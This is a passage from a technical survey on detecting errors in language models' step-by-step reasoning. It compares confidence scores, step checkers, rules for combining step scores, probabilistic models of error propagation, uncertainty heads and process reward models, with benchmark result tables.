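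They also used PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human-labelled solutions. Entailment agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 with the mean over each reference trace and 0.77 with the maximum. The graph version reached only 0.66, probably because these free-form solutions don't specify which steps depend on which, so each one became a simple chain.

The graph version substantially outperforms earlier methods on MoreHopQA, as Liu and colleagues state. They say the same of the simpler version, but the premise-checking method of Mukherjee and colleagues, which needs no answer key, beat the best of the simpler agreement scores for Llama (0.59 against 0.51) and Phi-4 (0.61 against 0.58).

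Without a verifier, there is often no answer key either. Liu and colleagues tested two substitutes for an answer key with the graph version on MoreHopQA, using either the traces that give the majority answer or all the traces as references.

| References | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with the correct answer | 0.647 | 0.808 | 0.662 |
| Traces with the majority answer | 0.573 | 0.784 | 0.661 |
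| All traces | 0.519 | 0.648 | 0.555 |

Choosing reference traces by majority vote barely reduced Phi-4's advantage over chance but removed about half of Llama's, because the vote was better at identifying correct traces for Phi-4. The traces it chose overlapped with the correct ones by about 80% for Phi-4 and about 28% for Llama. Most of Llama's references were presumably wrong, so a step could receive higher confidence for resembling a mistake.

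This makes the label-free version most useful for problems that the model usually solves anyway. We can't tell from the samples alone whether a problem is one of these, because a large majority of samples can agree on a wrong answer.

### Rare methods and shared mistakes

The pencils trace begins by converting to dozens. If every other solution multiplies 17 by 24 directly, the step "17 boxes hold 34 dozen pencils" gets a low score because no other solution has a matching step, even though it is correct.

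Liu and colleagues argue that an unusual but valid step will receive high confidence as long as it appears in at least one correct solution. Their formula doesn't support this, because it averages over all the correct solutions used as references. A step that matches one of ten references perfectly and the others not at all scores 0.1. Taking the maximum instead would raise the score to 1, but it could also give an erroneous step a high score if the same error appears in a single reference that reached the right answer by luck.

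Matching by structure solves only part of the problem. The graph version can align two solutions that compute the same quantities in a different order or in different words, but "34 dozen" still has no match if no other solution computes that quantity.

Liu and colleagues flagged the fifth of steps with the lowest graph scores and found that 15 to 22% of them were correct, depending on the model and dataset. This false alarm rate is low partly because wrong steps were very common in the test data. For Llama on GSM8K, 15.9% of the flagged steps and 62.9% of the remaining steps were correct, which implies that about 46% of all steps were wrong. If only 5% of steps were wrong, and the score still flagged the same share of wrong steps and the same share of correct steps, about three quarters of the flagged steps would be correct.

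A shared misconception is harder to handle than a rare method because the samples agree on it. With an answer key, the method discards traces that contain the misconception, as long as it changes the final answer. Without a key, the mistake becomes the consensus, and the score penalises a trace that avoids it. This case underlies Chen and colleagues' objection that such scores only cluster outputs.

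The most direct way to detect errors that a model repeats is to use a different model, which doesn't have to be stronger. Tan and colleagues added hidden states from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B to their detector, which raised its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors in short science answers from 0.825 to 0.845. Using Llama-3.1-70B instead raised it to 0.879.

### The model's own verdict

A simpler method is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when judging an answer it has proposed. Larger models were well calibrated on true-or-false questions in a suitable format. Their self-evaluation improved further when they saw several of their own samples before judging one of them.

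The table above is weak evidence against asking a model about its steps. It gives P(True) an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53 for single steps, which would make it useless, but a technical problem may explain these scores. In all nine settings, P(True)'s calibration error was within 0.03 of the accuracy of the steps it ranked in the top 80%. The two would be about equal if every step had a confidence of zero, so the confidence was probably close to zero for nearly every step. A model is unlikely to judge almost everything it wrote to be false. More likely, it put its verdict in a different token from the one whose probability the program read.

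P(True) can detect errors in whole answers to some extent. In Tan and colleagues' tests of four models, its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for errors that varied between samples and 0.53 to 0.75 for errors that appeared in every sample. Semantic entropy was near or below chance on the repeated errors, so a model's verdict on its own answer can contain some information that agreement between samples lacks.

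One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with closed models. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, GPT-5.5 judged each option of medical multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence. The AUROC was 0.69 and the calibration error was 0.085.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models on four benchmarks and found that their stated confidence predicted whether they would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers better than a score based on token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) finds that longer reasoning inflates stated confidence, which is a problem for scoring the late steps of a long trace.

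Models' hidden states seem to contain better information about uncertainty than their stated confidence does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), reasoning models were overconfident on factual questions, while a simple classifier trained on their hidden states was well calibrated. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to output the classifier's score reduced its calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar datasets and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar ones. The method requires labelled answers for training, and the result covers only final answers.

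How decisively a model words a step is another form of self-assessment. Gani and colleagues had a judge model rate this for each step. The DeepSeek model above averaged 0.83 on AIME and 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, a drop about twice as large as the drop in agreement. Even 0.68 was high, given that the model got 94% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions wrong.

### Checking one claim at a time

The last step of the pencils trace is "360 + 25 = 375, so the school has 375 pencils". The equation is false but the conclusion is true, so a yes-or-no question about the whole step has no good answer. Splitting the step into these two claims makes it easy to answer a yes-or-no question about each.

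*NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a checking method on this idea. It divides each step into atomic claims, called nodes. For each node, a model reads the problem and the nodes it has already accepted, then answers "correct" or "incorrect" in at most four tokens. The model answers three times, and the node is rejected either by majority vote or if any answer is "incorrect". The procedure stops at the first rejected node and marks it as the error. If the model catches a false premise, that premise should therefore never reach later checks.

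They compared this with having the model reason about the whole solution at once and taking a majority vote over eight attempts. The values are average F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Model | Whole solution, eight votes | Node by node, three votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.3 | 61.4 or 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 58.0 |

Two values appear for the 32-billion-parameter model because the paper's results are inconsistent. The main comparison gives 69.0 for the yes-or-no checks. The two later analyses give 61.4 for these checks and 69.0 for a version that reasons before each verdict, so 61.4 is probably right.

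The gains shrink for the larger models and disappear for Llama. Llama's average was unchanged, but its judgments changed substantially. On olympiad problems, node-by-node checking raised the share of errors it located from 31.0% to 49.0%, but lowered the share of fully correct solutions it accepted from 94.1% to 54.3%.

More checks mean more chances for a false alarm. If a correct solution has ten claims and the model wrongly rejects each one 5% of the time, the whole solution passes 60% of the time. With three independent answers per claim, a majority vote raises this to 93%, while rejecting a claim if any answer is "incorrect" lowers it to 21%. In practice the answers come from the same model reading the same text, so a majority vote will help less.

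Zhang and colleagues report an average of 28 tokens per solution for the yes-or-no checks, compared with 1,619 for eight votes on the whole solution. The 28 must include only generated tokens, because the problem statement alone is often longer than that. The model has to reread the problem and the accepted claims for each node, so the saving in total computation is smaller.

The steps also have to be divided into claims correctly. You et al. assume this has been done, and note that ARES can't detect errors inside a claim. *ChainUQ* also divides traces into claims and has a judge model label each one, but it uses the labels to adjust the confidence in the whole response.

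Atomic claims make arithmetic slips and miscopied numbers easier to spot. They help less with a shared misconception. If a model has learned a false theorem, it will mark the theorem as true even when it is stated as a single short claim, and will probably do so all three times.

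## How errors carry over from one step to the next

Errors in different steps are related, so even with a good score for every step, it is unclear how far to trust the whole trace. In the pencils trace, for example, the subtraction is valid, but its result is false because it uses the wrong product from an earlier step. Treating the truth of each step as independent would count the same mistake twice.

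A mistake can also make new mistakes more likely. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested models on tasks such as permutation puzzles, which require tracking an exact state through a long series of operations. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If errors were independent, the two rates would be equal. Some of the gap may come from difficult puzzles raising the error rate at every step, rather than from one error causing the next.

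*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this build-up with a simple recurrence. If $\bar q$ is the chance that a step fails when everything before it is correct, and $c$ is the strength of the effect of earlier errors, then

$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

With $\bar q = 0.02$ and $c = 0.1$, the first step fails 2% of the time and the tenth 4.7%. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. A rising failure rate would not confirm the formula, because later steps may be harder.

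The formula also leaves out the possibility that a model corrects an earlier error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) replaced a correct step about mitochondria with the false claim that the Golgi apparatus is the cell's main site of energy production. A model can ignore the planted claim, correct it, or follow it to the wrong answer, and the error carries over only in the last case.

### Product, minimum, mean and last step

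The table applies four common ways of combining step scores to three invented traces.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nine steps at 0.99, with a fourth step at 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Two steps at 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is exactly the probability of an error-free trace. Guo and colleagues rely on this to bound a model's accuracy without assuming that errors are independent. People often say the product requires that assumption, but it does so only if each score is the overall probability that the step is correct, whether or not the earlier steps were.

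If each of ten steps has an overall probability of 0.95 of being correct, and we assume nothing about how their errors are related, the chance that all ten are correct is between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no trace contains two errors, and 95% if all ten steps always fail together. The lowest step score is therefore the most optimistic estimate for the whole trace that is consistent with the scores.

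Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, report figures that allow a rough check of whether errors are independent in real data. Their model correctly answered 81.2% of the questions in CoQA, a set of conversations about text passages, averaging 13.5 questions each. If errors were independent, it would get about 6% of conversations entirely right. It got 16.1% entirely right, so errors seem to cluster, although differences in length and difficulty between conversations would also raise the 16.1%.

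The mean estimates the share of steps that are correct, which is a different quantity. The mean for the second trace in the table is 0.92, even though one step is probably wrong and could invalidate everything after it.

Using only the last step's score makes sense when that score already reflects the whole trace, as an estimate of success probability does. If the success probability is 0.95 after each of ten steps, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95, and multiplying the ten values would wrongly give 0.60. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation for their finding that the last score works best for process reward models trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum works better for those trained on labels from people or judge models.

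Other experiments mostly agree. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) used a reward model trained on sampled outcomes and also found that the last step's score outperformed the minimum and the product of the step scores. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last step's score did poorly with reward models trained on human step labels and much better with those trained on outcomes. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), the minimum beat both the arithmetic and geometric means by a large margin for scores of step validity.

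The minimum is not always the most accurate choice. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better, but the researchers chose the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this principle holds only for reasoning without backtracking. If a model writes a wrong step and then corrects it, the minimum stays low even though the final answer may be right. The minimum also depends on one score, so underestimating a single step can give a good trace a low score.

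The product has a different weakness: it favours short traces. In the table it ranks two doubtful steps (0.64) above ten fairly safe ones (0.60). Deleting one of the ten steps would raise their product to 0.63 without improving the reasoning, but the geometric mean would stay at 0.95. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) tests this by deleting steps from solutions, rescoring the shortened solutions and ranking them against other candidates. In all 14 combinations of reward model and benchmark, deletions changed the chosen solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean. Checking the final answer may not reveal the problem, because a solution can have the same answer even after a necessary step is deleted.

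Some rules also use the order of the steps. *Temporalizing Confidence* (Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues, 2025) limits each step's confidence to the lowest earlier confidence plus a small margin. With a margin of 0.05, the confidences 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 become 0.8 followed by four values of 0.85. On 1,296 versions of Chinese university entrance questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a calibration error of 0.107 with this rule, compared with 0.324 for a single overall confidence. But the model was badly overconfident, so a rule that can only lower confidence would probably improve calibration even if it lowered confidence in the wrong steps.

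### A hidden Markov model of step correctness

A hidden Markov model allows an error to affect later steps, but not indefinitely. In *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues treat the correctness of each step as a hidden state that depends on the previous step's state. The confidence scores are noisy evidence about these states.

The following example has four steps, and "correct" means that a step's claim is true. To keep the arithmetic short, each step's confidence is either high or low. All the probabilities are invented:

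- The first step is correct with probability 0.9.
- After a correct step, the next is correct with probability 0.9. After a wrong step, the next is correct with probability 0.1.
- A correct step has high confidence with probability 0.9, and a wrong step with probability 0.6.

| Step | Confidence | Probability correct, judged alone | Using the steps so far | Using the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
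| 1 | High | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 2 | High | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Low | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 4 | High | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The fourth column comes from the forward half of the calculation. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, use the same kind of update, which they write as

$$\pi_t(s) \propto \ell_s(o_t)\sum_{s'} A_{s's}\,\pi_{t-1}(s').$$

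Here $\pi_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ after step $t$, $A_{s's}$ is the probability of moving from state $s'$ to $s$, and $\ell_s(o_t)$ is the probability of observing confidence $o_t$ when the state is $s$. For step 4, the probability of being correct before accounting for the step's confidence is 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.52. High confidence then gives weights of 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.46 for correct and 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.29 for wrong. Dividing 0.46 by the sum of the two weights gives an updated probability of being correct of about 0.62.

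Step 4 looks as good as step 1 when judged alone, but the doubt about step 3 carries over to it. Saravanakumar and colleagues call this effect sequential contamination. Its strength depends on the chance of recovery, which is the probability that a step is correct after a wrong one. If that probability were also 0.9, earlier steps would make no difference, and the fourth column would match the third.

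The backward half of the calculation adds evidence from later steps. It lowers the estimate for step 2 from 0.89 to 0.78, even though that step had high confidence, because low confidence at step 3 is more likely if the reasoning had already gone wrong.

Multiplying the four probabilities in the last column gives 0.26, but under the same model the probability that all four steps are correct is 0.55. The product is too low because it counts the same suspected error at several steps. When a method's step probabilities already include doubt about earlier steps, multiplying them doesn't give the probability that all the steps are correct.

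On GSM8K and MATH, Saravanakumar and colleagues report a calibration error 76% lower than that of the best heuristic baseline. When the model used these probabilities to decide when to reconsider its reasoning, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points, but the model used twice as many tokens. They also show that deciding this way beats a simple threshold on the raw scores if the hidden Markov model is accurate.

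Song and colleagues found that a two-state filter improved calibration more reliably than ranking. They tested it in nine settings, using it to predict whether a trace would end in a correct answer. Given a single numerical score per prefix, the filter had a better Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) than a moving average in all nine settings, but its AUROC, which measures ranking, was below that of the best simple baseline in eight. Ranking improved mainly with other kinds of evidence. For example, phrases that signal calculation or self-correction raised AUROC by 0.110 on the hardest MATH-500 problems.

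They also describe the model as misspecified because their observations are cumulative. If a score depends on the entire prefix, one doubtful passage can lower the score at many later points, and the filter counts each low value as new evidence.

The model's probabilities are also hard to set without a verifier. Song and colleagues label every prefix of the trace by whether the final answer is correct. This avoids the need to label individual steps, but the hidden state then represents how likely the trace is to reach a correct answer, not whether a step is correct.

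### Latent veracity inference

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, use the correct answer as evidence about which steps are true. They give each step an unobserved mark, true or false, and look for the set of marks that best fits the answer. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the trace, $v$ the marks and $y^*$ the correct answer, the value of a set of marks is

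$$R(v) = P_{\mathrm{LM}}(v \mid x, z)\,P_{\mathrm{LM}}(y^* \mid x, z, v).$$

The first factor is how plausible the language model finds the marks, and the second is how likely it is to give the correct answer after reading them. A trace of 13 steps has 8,192 possible sets of marks, so the method, Veracity Search, doesn't try them all:

1. Choose initial marks one step at a time, taking whichever mark makes the correct answer and the marks so far more probable.
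2. Pick a step at random and consider reversing its mark.
3. Accept the change if it raises $R$. Otherwise, accept it with probability $(R_{\text{new}}/R_{\text{old}})^{\beta}$.
4. Repeat, gradually increasing $\beta$ so that the search becomes less willing to accept a worse set.

Suppose marking the pencils product as false raises $R$ from 0.002 to 0.010. The search accepts the change. If it later proposes changing the mark back, it accepts the reversal with probability 0.2 when $\beta = 1$, and 0.04 when $\beta = 2$. Accepting some worse sets of marks helps the search escape from sets that no single change can improve.

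Kim and colleagues measured the share of marks that matched the true ones. The baseline prompts also gave the model the correct answer, so the advantage does not come from the answer alone.

| Model and dataset | Best prompting baseline | Veracity Search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ProntoQA (logic) | 0.692 | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.590 | 0.931 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.695 | 0.751 |
| Llama-3-8B, ProntoQA (logic) | 0.536 | 0.964 |
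| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.535 | 0.903 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.646 |

The gains are much smaller on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues explain that marking a yes-or-no statement as false also corrects it, but marking a calculation as false does not give the model the right number.

Most of the traces were also artificial. For ProntoQA, the researchers took correct proofs and negated some statements at random. The later statements still came from the original proofs, so these traces contain few valid conclusions drawn from false premises, which are the hard case when errors carry over.

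Relying on the answer could also cause a problem when errors cancel. The pencils trace ends in the correct answer, 375, so marking all four steps as true already makes that answer very likely. The search would then be unlikely to mark the product or the final addition as false.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict, without access to the correct answer, the marks that Veracity Search had found for 5,000 ProntoQA traces. On new problems from the same dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model matched about 95% of the true marks, compared with about 66% for direct prompting.

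Kim and colleagues then negated the statements that the fine-tuned model marked as false and had the model answer the question from the repaired trace. They report that accuracy, averaged over three proof lengths, rose from 57% to 72% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 57% to 84% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When the marks came from direct prompting, accuracy fell to 54% and 53%, respectively. The gains were smaller in a general self-correction procedure, where a model has to rewrite a wrong step instead of just negating it.

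### Where an error starts and where it shows

An error may become visible only several steps after it was made. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a model search its own failed solution for the step where the error began. According to the prompt, a misread problem "can look fine for several follow-on steps".

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a reasoning trace about a ten-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. The second step makes an unsupported claim about the cause. The third and fourth steps discuss genetic risk and immune cells and look reasonable. The fifth mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV, a method that checks each part of a trace against what came before, identified the fifth step as the error rather than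 the second.

Wang and colleagues' own method, PRO, identified the second. It needs no training and has three stages:

1. A language model checks whether each step follows from the question and the accepted earlier steps (the incoming check), and whether it is a sound basis for the next step (the outgoing check).
2. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, the method divides that step and the next into smaller pieces and checks them again.
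3. If a problem remains, the model lists up to five steps where the error might have started. It rewrites each one, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and chooses the most likely origin.

They prove that adding the outgoing check never delays the first flag and sometimes brings it forward. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since any additional reason to flag a step, even a bad one, would have the same effect.

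On 400 GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, where people had marked the first error, PRO was only slightly better than GoV. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRO located 76.8% of first errors and GoV located 71.0%, but PRO accepted fewer of the correct solutions (90.7% against 97.4%). With the 32-billion-parameter version, both methods located 68.1% of the errors.

The differences were larger on 450 medical traces, half of which contained a planted error.

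| Model | First errors located, GoV | First errors located, PRO | Correct traces accepted, GoV | Correct traces accepted, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 40.0% | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 80.4% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 42.2% | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.4% | 27.1% | 88.4% | 86.7% |

PRO found more error origins than GoV with every model but also raised more false alarms. Because half the traces were correct, each method's overall accuracy is the average of its percentages for correct and incorrect traces. For the first three models, the two methods' overall accuracy differs by less than one percentage point. Only Llama shows a clear gain with PRO, from 50.4% to 56.9%.

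The best evidence that PRO helps with carried-over errors comes from sums arranged in a triangle, where the researchers could vary the depth of the reasoning. On the smallest triangle, GoV scored slightly higher than PRO (99.4 against 98.4). PRO scored higher on the larger ones, and its lead grew with each increase in size, reaching 56.5 against 46.6 on the largest.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the last stage, which compares candidate origins of an error. On the GSM8K solutions with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRO's F1 score, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions, was 79.1. It fell to 57.8 without the comparison, but was 68.6 when the outgoing check and the finer division were removed as well. The extra checks therefore help suggest where to look, but they lowered F1 when their first flag was taken as the answer.

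### Scoring each step or the whole response

Mavi and colleagues compared two ways of detecting failures. The first gives the whole response a single score. The second scores each step given the earlier ones and flags the response if any step's confidence is too low, which amounts to using the minimum confidence across steps.

They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to solve GSM8K problems with a calculator and to answer CoQA questions. GPT-5 labeled the results by comparing them with reference answers and steps, and its labels were more than 96% accurate in a manual check of 100 samples per dataset. The table shows AUROCs for detecting responses that contain an error. "Trained scorer" is another copy of the Llama model, fine-tuned to predict correctness, and the last row is a classifier trained on hidden states.

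| Source of the score | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, steps | CoQA, whole | CoQA, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.2-11B as judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Trained scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Hidden states | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

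On CoQA, every method did better when it scored each step than when it gave all the steps a single score. Each step is a separate question with its own answer, so a single score has to cover more than a dozen answers.

On GSM8K, scoring the whole response worked better than scoring steps for three of the six methods, and by a wide margin for two of them. Mavi and colleagues suggest that calculator outputs inserted between the steps distort the logits that self-certainty depends on. They attribute GPT-4.1-mini's high whole-response score to its stronger reasoning, but this doesn't explain why the same model did so much worse on steps. A judge given the whole solution may do better because it can use later steps to recognise an earlier mistake, as PRO does, while a judge of a single step has only what came before. The minimum's sensitivity to a single bad score may also contribute.

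In 60 of the 879 GSM8K test cases, the model reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Scoring individual steps usually detected more of these cases than scoring whole responses. The trained scorer detected 60% of them from steps and 37% from whole responses, but GPT-4.1-mini again did better with whole responses (50%, against 30% from steps).

When training the scorer, Mavi and colleagues replaced all the earlier steps with correct ones, so it never saw a step that built on a mistake. This limits what its step results can show about carried-over errors, because in use the scorer has to judge steps that follow the model's own errors.

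## Trained estimators and the comparison with step labels

In Mavi and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on labelled steps gave the best step scores, but such labels take a lot of work to produce. According to *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), the Qwen2.5-Math process reward models needed 860,000 training examples, and one pipeline for labelling steps with a judge model uses an estimated 17 billion tokens. Some researchers have therefore tried to train estimators of step errors without any human labels.

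### Uncertainty heads

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, attach a small network, called an uncertainty head, to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. The head has fewer than 10 million parameters and works on numbers that the model computes anyway as it writes:

1. For each token of a step, the head takes the model's attention weights on the one to three preceding tokens (how strongly the model drew on them) and the logits of the most likely candidate tokens.
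2. A linear layer turns these numbers into a vector for each token, and one transformer layer combines information across the tokens of the step.
3. The head averages the token vectors over the step.
4. A two-layer classifier converts the average into a probability that the step is wrong.

The head can only learn which patterns of attention and probability tend to accompany mistakes. It can't redo a calculation because its inputs don't include the text.

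For training, Qwen3-8B wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, and a judge model labelled every step. One head learned from DeepSeek-R1's labels, which cost more than $2,000, and the other from Qwen3-8B's own labels. The training loss weights one of the two classes three times as heavily as the other, presumably because wrong steps are rarer.

Both judges saw the reference answer to each problem, so the "self-labelled" data depended on more than the model. Ni and colleagues say that the method needs no verifiable final answers. This is true in that a judge can compare a proof with a reference proof, but someone still has to supply the reference.

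A head works only with the model it was trained on, while a process reward model reads text, so it can score any model's steps. The conference version of the paper is *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (2026). MBZUAI, a university where some of the authors work, describes a variant that reads hidden states instead of attention and logits. *HSRM* (2026) describes an even smaller verifier, with 2 million parameters, that reads hidden states only at step boundaries.

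### The comparison on the same steps

Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve problems from eight datasets and used DeepSeek-R1 to label the steps. Both heads had been trained only on mathematics. ProofNet contains undergraduate proofs, and the trip, meeting and calendar problems test planning. Semantic entropy, lexical similarity and the degree matrix each used ten alternative versions of every step, and the last two measure how alike those versions are. The table gives PR-AUC for finding wrong steps.

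| Method | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet | Trips | Meetings | Calendar | StrategyQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 0.524 | 0.588 | 0.486 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| **Untrained scores** | | | | | | | | |
| Sequence probability | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.194 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.483 | 0.114 | 0.259 |
| Token entropy | 0.212 | 0.122 | 0.185 | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.443 | 0.119 | 0.227 |
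| Perplexity | 0.205 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.519 | 0.572 | 0.418 | 0.110 | 0.228 |
| Self-certainty | 0.213 | 0.101 | 0.155 | 0.516 | 0.643 | 0.482 | 0.120 | 0.243 |
| CCP | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.168 | 0.584 | 0.645 | 0.452 | 0.119 | 0.235 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.059 | 0.172 | 0.535 | 0.608 | 0.490 | 0.126 | 0.263 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0.173 | 0.565 | 0.610 | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.265 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.250 | 0.119 | 0.170 | 0.569 | 0.603 | 0.490 | 0.120 | 0.254 |
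| Degree matrix | 0.227 | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0.534 | 0.597 | 0.484 | 0.107 | 0.258 |
| **Process reward models** | | | | | | | | |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 0.283 | 0.412 | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.532 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.408 |
| H4-Qwen2.5-PRM-1.5B | 0.259 | 0.171 | 0.159 | 0.597 | 0.633 | 0.495 | 0.213 | 0.228 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.380 | 0.405 | 0.147 | 0.662 | 0.660 | 0.657 | 0.284 | 0.415 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | 0.289 | 0.540 | 0.136 | 0.583 | 0.579 | 0.504 | 0.390 | 0.518 |
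| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 0.233 | 0.537 | 0.118 | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.499 | 0.349 | 0.415 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 0.534 | 0.624 | 0.329 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.328 | 0.330 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.727 | 0.362 | 0.404 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.334 | 0.429 |
| **Uncertainty heads** | | | | | | | | |
| Self-labelled | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.260 | 0.735 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
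| DeepSeek-labelled | 0.465 | 0.616 | 0.243 | 0.740 | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.395 | 0.361 |

Most of the untrained scores are a little better than chance. On MATH, sequence probability has a PR-AUC of 0.221 and semantic entropy 0.257, against 0.173 for a random score. The self-labelled head has 0.529, almost the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model hundreds of times larger. At 0.529, precision averages about a half over the wrong steps, so many correct steps are still flagged as wrong.

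Semantic entropy needs ten extra samples per step, but averaged over the eight datasets it does no better than sequence probability (0.324 against 0.326). On calendar planning and StrategyQA, it performs at chance level. This failure may be partly specific to Qwen3-8B. A second comparison used Phi-4 and did not include semantic entropy. In that comparison, sequence probability had a PR-AUC of 0.252 on StrategyQA (chance was 0.172) and 0.380 on calendar planning (chance was 0.324).

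The chance level for Qwen3-8B on StrategyQA is in doubt. The random score has a PR-AUC of 0.116, but the paper's description of the dataset implies that 18.9% of the steps are wrong, which would put chance at about 0.189. If the higher figure is right, every untrained score is below chance.

The heads beat all the process reward models on the three planning tasks and StrategyQA, but the process reward models lead on mathematics and ScienceQA. Small gaps on GSM8K are weak evidence because only about 60 of its steps are wrong. With Phi-4, a head trained on Qwen3-8B's labels averaged 0.448, compared with 0.474 for the best process reward model.

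The two kinds of estimator also seem to catch partly different errors. A logistic regression on a head's score and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K had a PR-AUC of 0.613 on MATH, against 0.586 for the process reward model alone. (It is unclear which head this was, because the paper prints the self-labelled head's results under the other head's name.)

More accurate step scores barely improved the choice of answers. Ni and colleagues sampled 5 or 10 traces per problem and chose the one whose worst step had the best score. Average accuracy was 62.8% with the DeepSeek-labelled head and 62.7% with sequence probability, although the head was far better at finding wrong steps. Much of sequence probability's success came from trip planning, where choosing the trace with the fewest steps worked even better.

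### How the judge's labels affect the scores

All of these results depend on DeepSeek-R1's labels. Ni and colleagues compared them with human labels and found that the two agreed on 95.3% of 17,067 PRM800K steps. On smaller samples, agreement was 91 to 96% for the planning tasks, 95.9% for StrategyQA, 99.3% for ScienceQA and 87.1% for ProofNet.

Raw agreement can be high simply because most steps are right. The random score's PR-AUC suggests that about 15% of the ProofNet steps are labelled wrong (the dataset description implies 18%). If people marked a similar share wrong, a judge that called every step correct would agree with them about 85% of the time. In the ProofNet audit, the judge agreed with people on 87.1% of steps, but the audit covered only 193 steps, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. By this measure, the judge may be hardly better than one that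 calls every step correct. Precision and recall on the wrong steps would be more informative.

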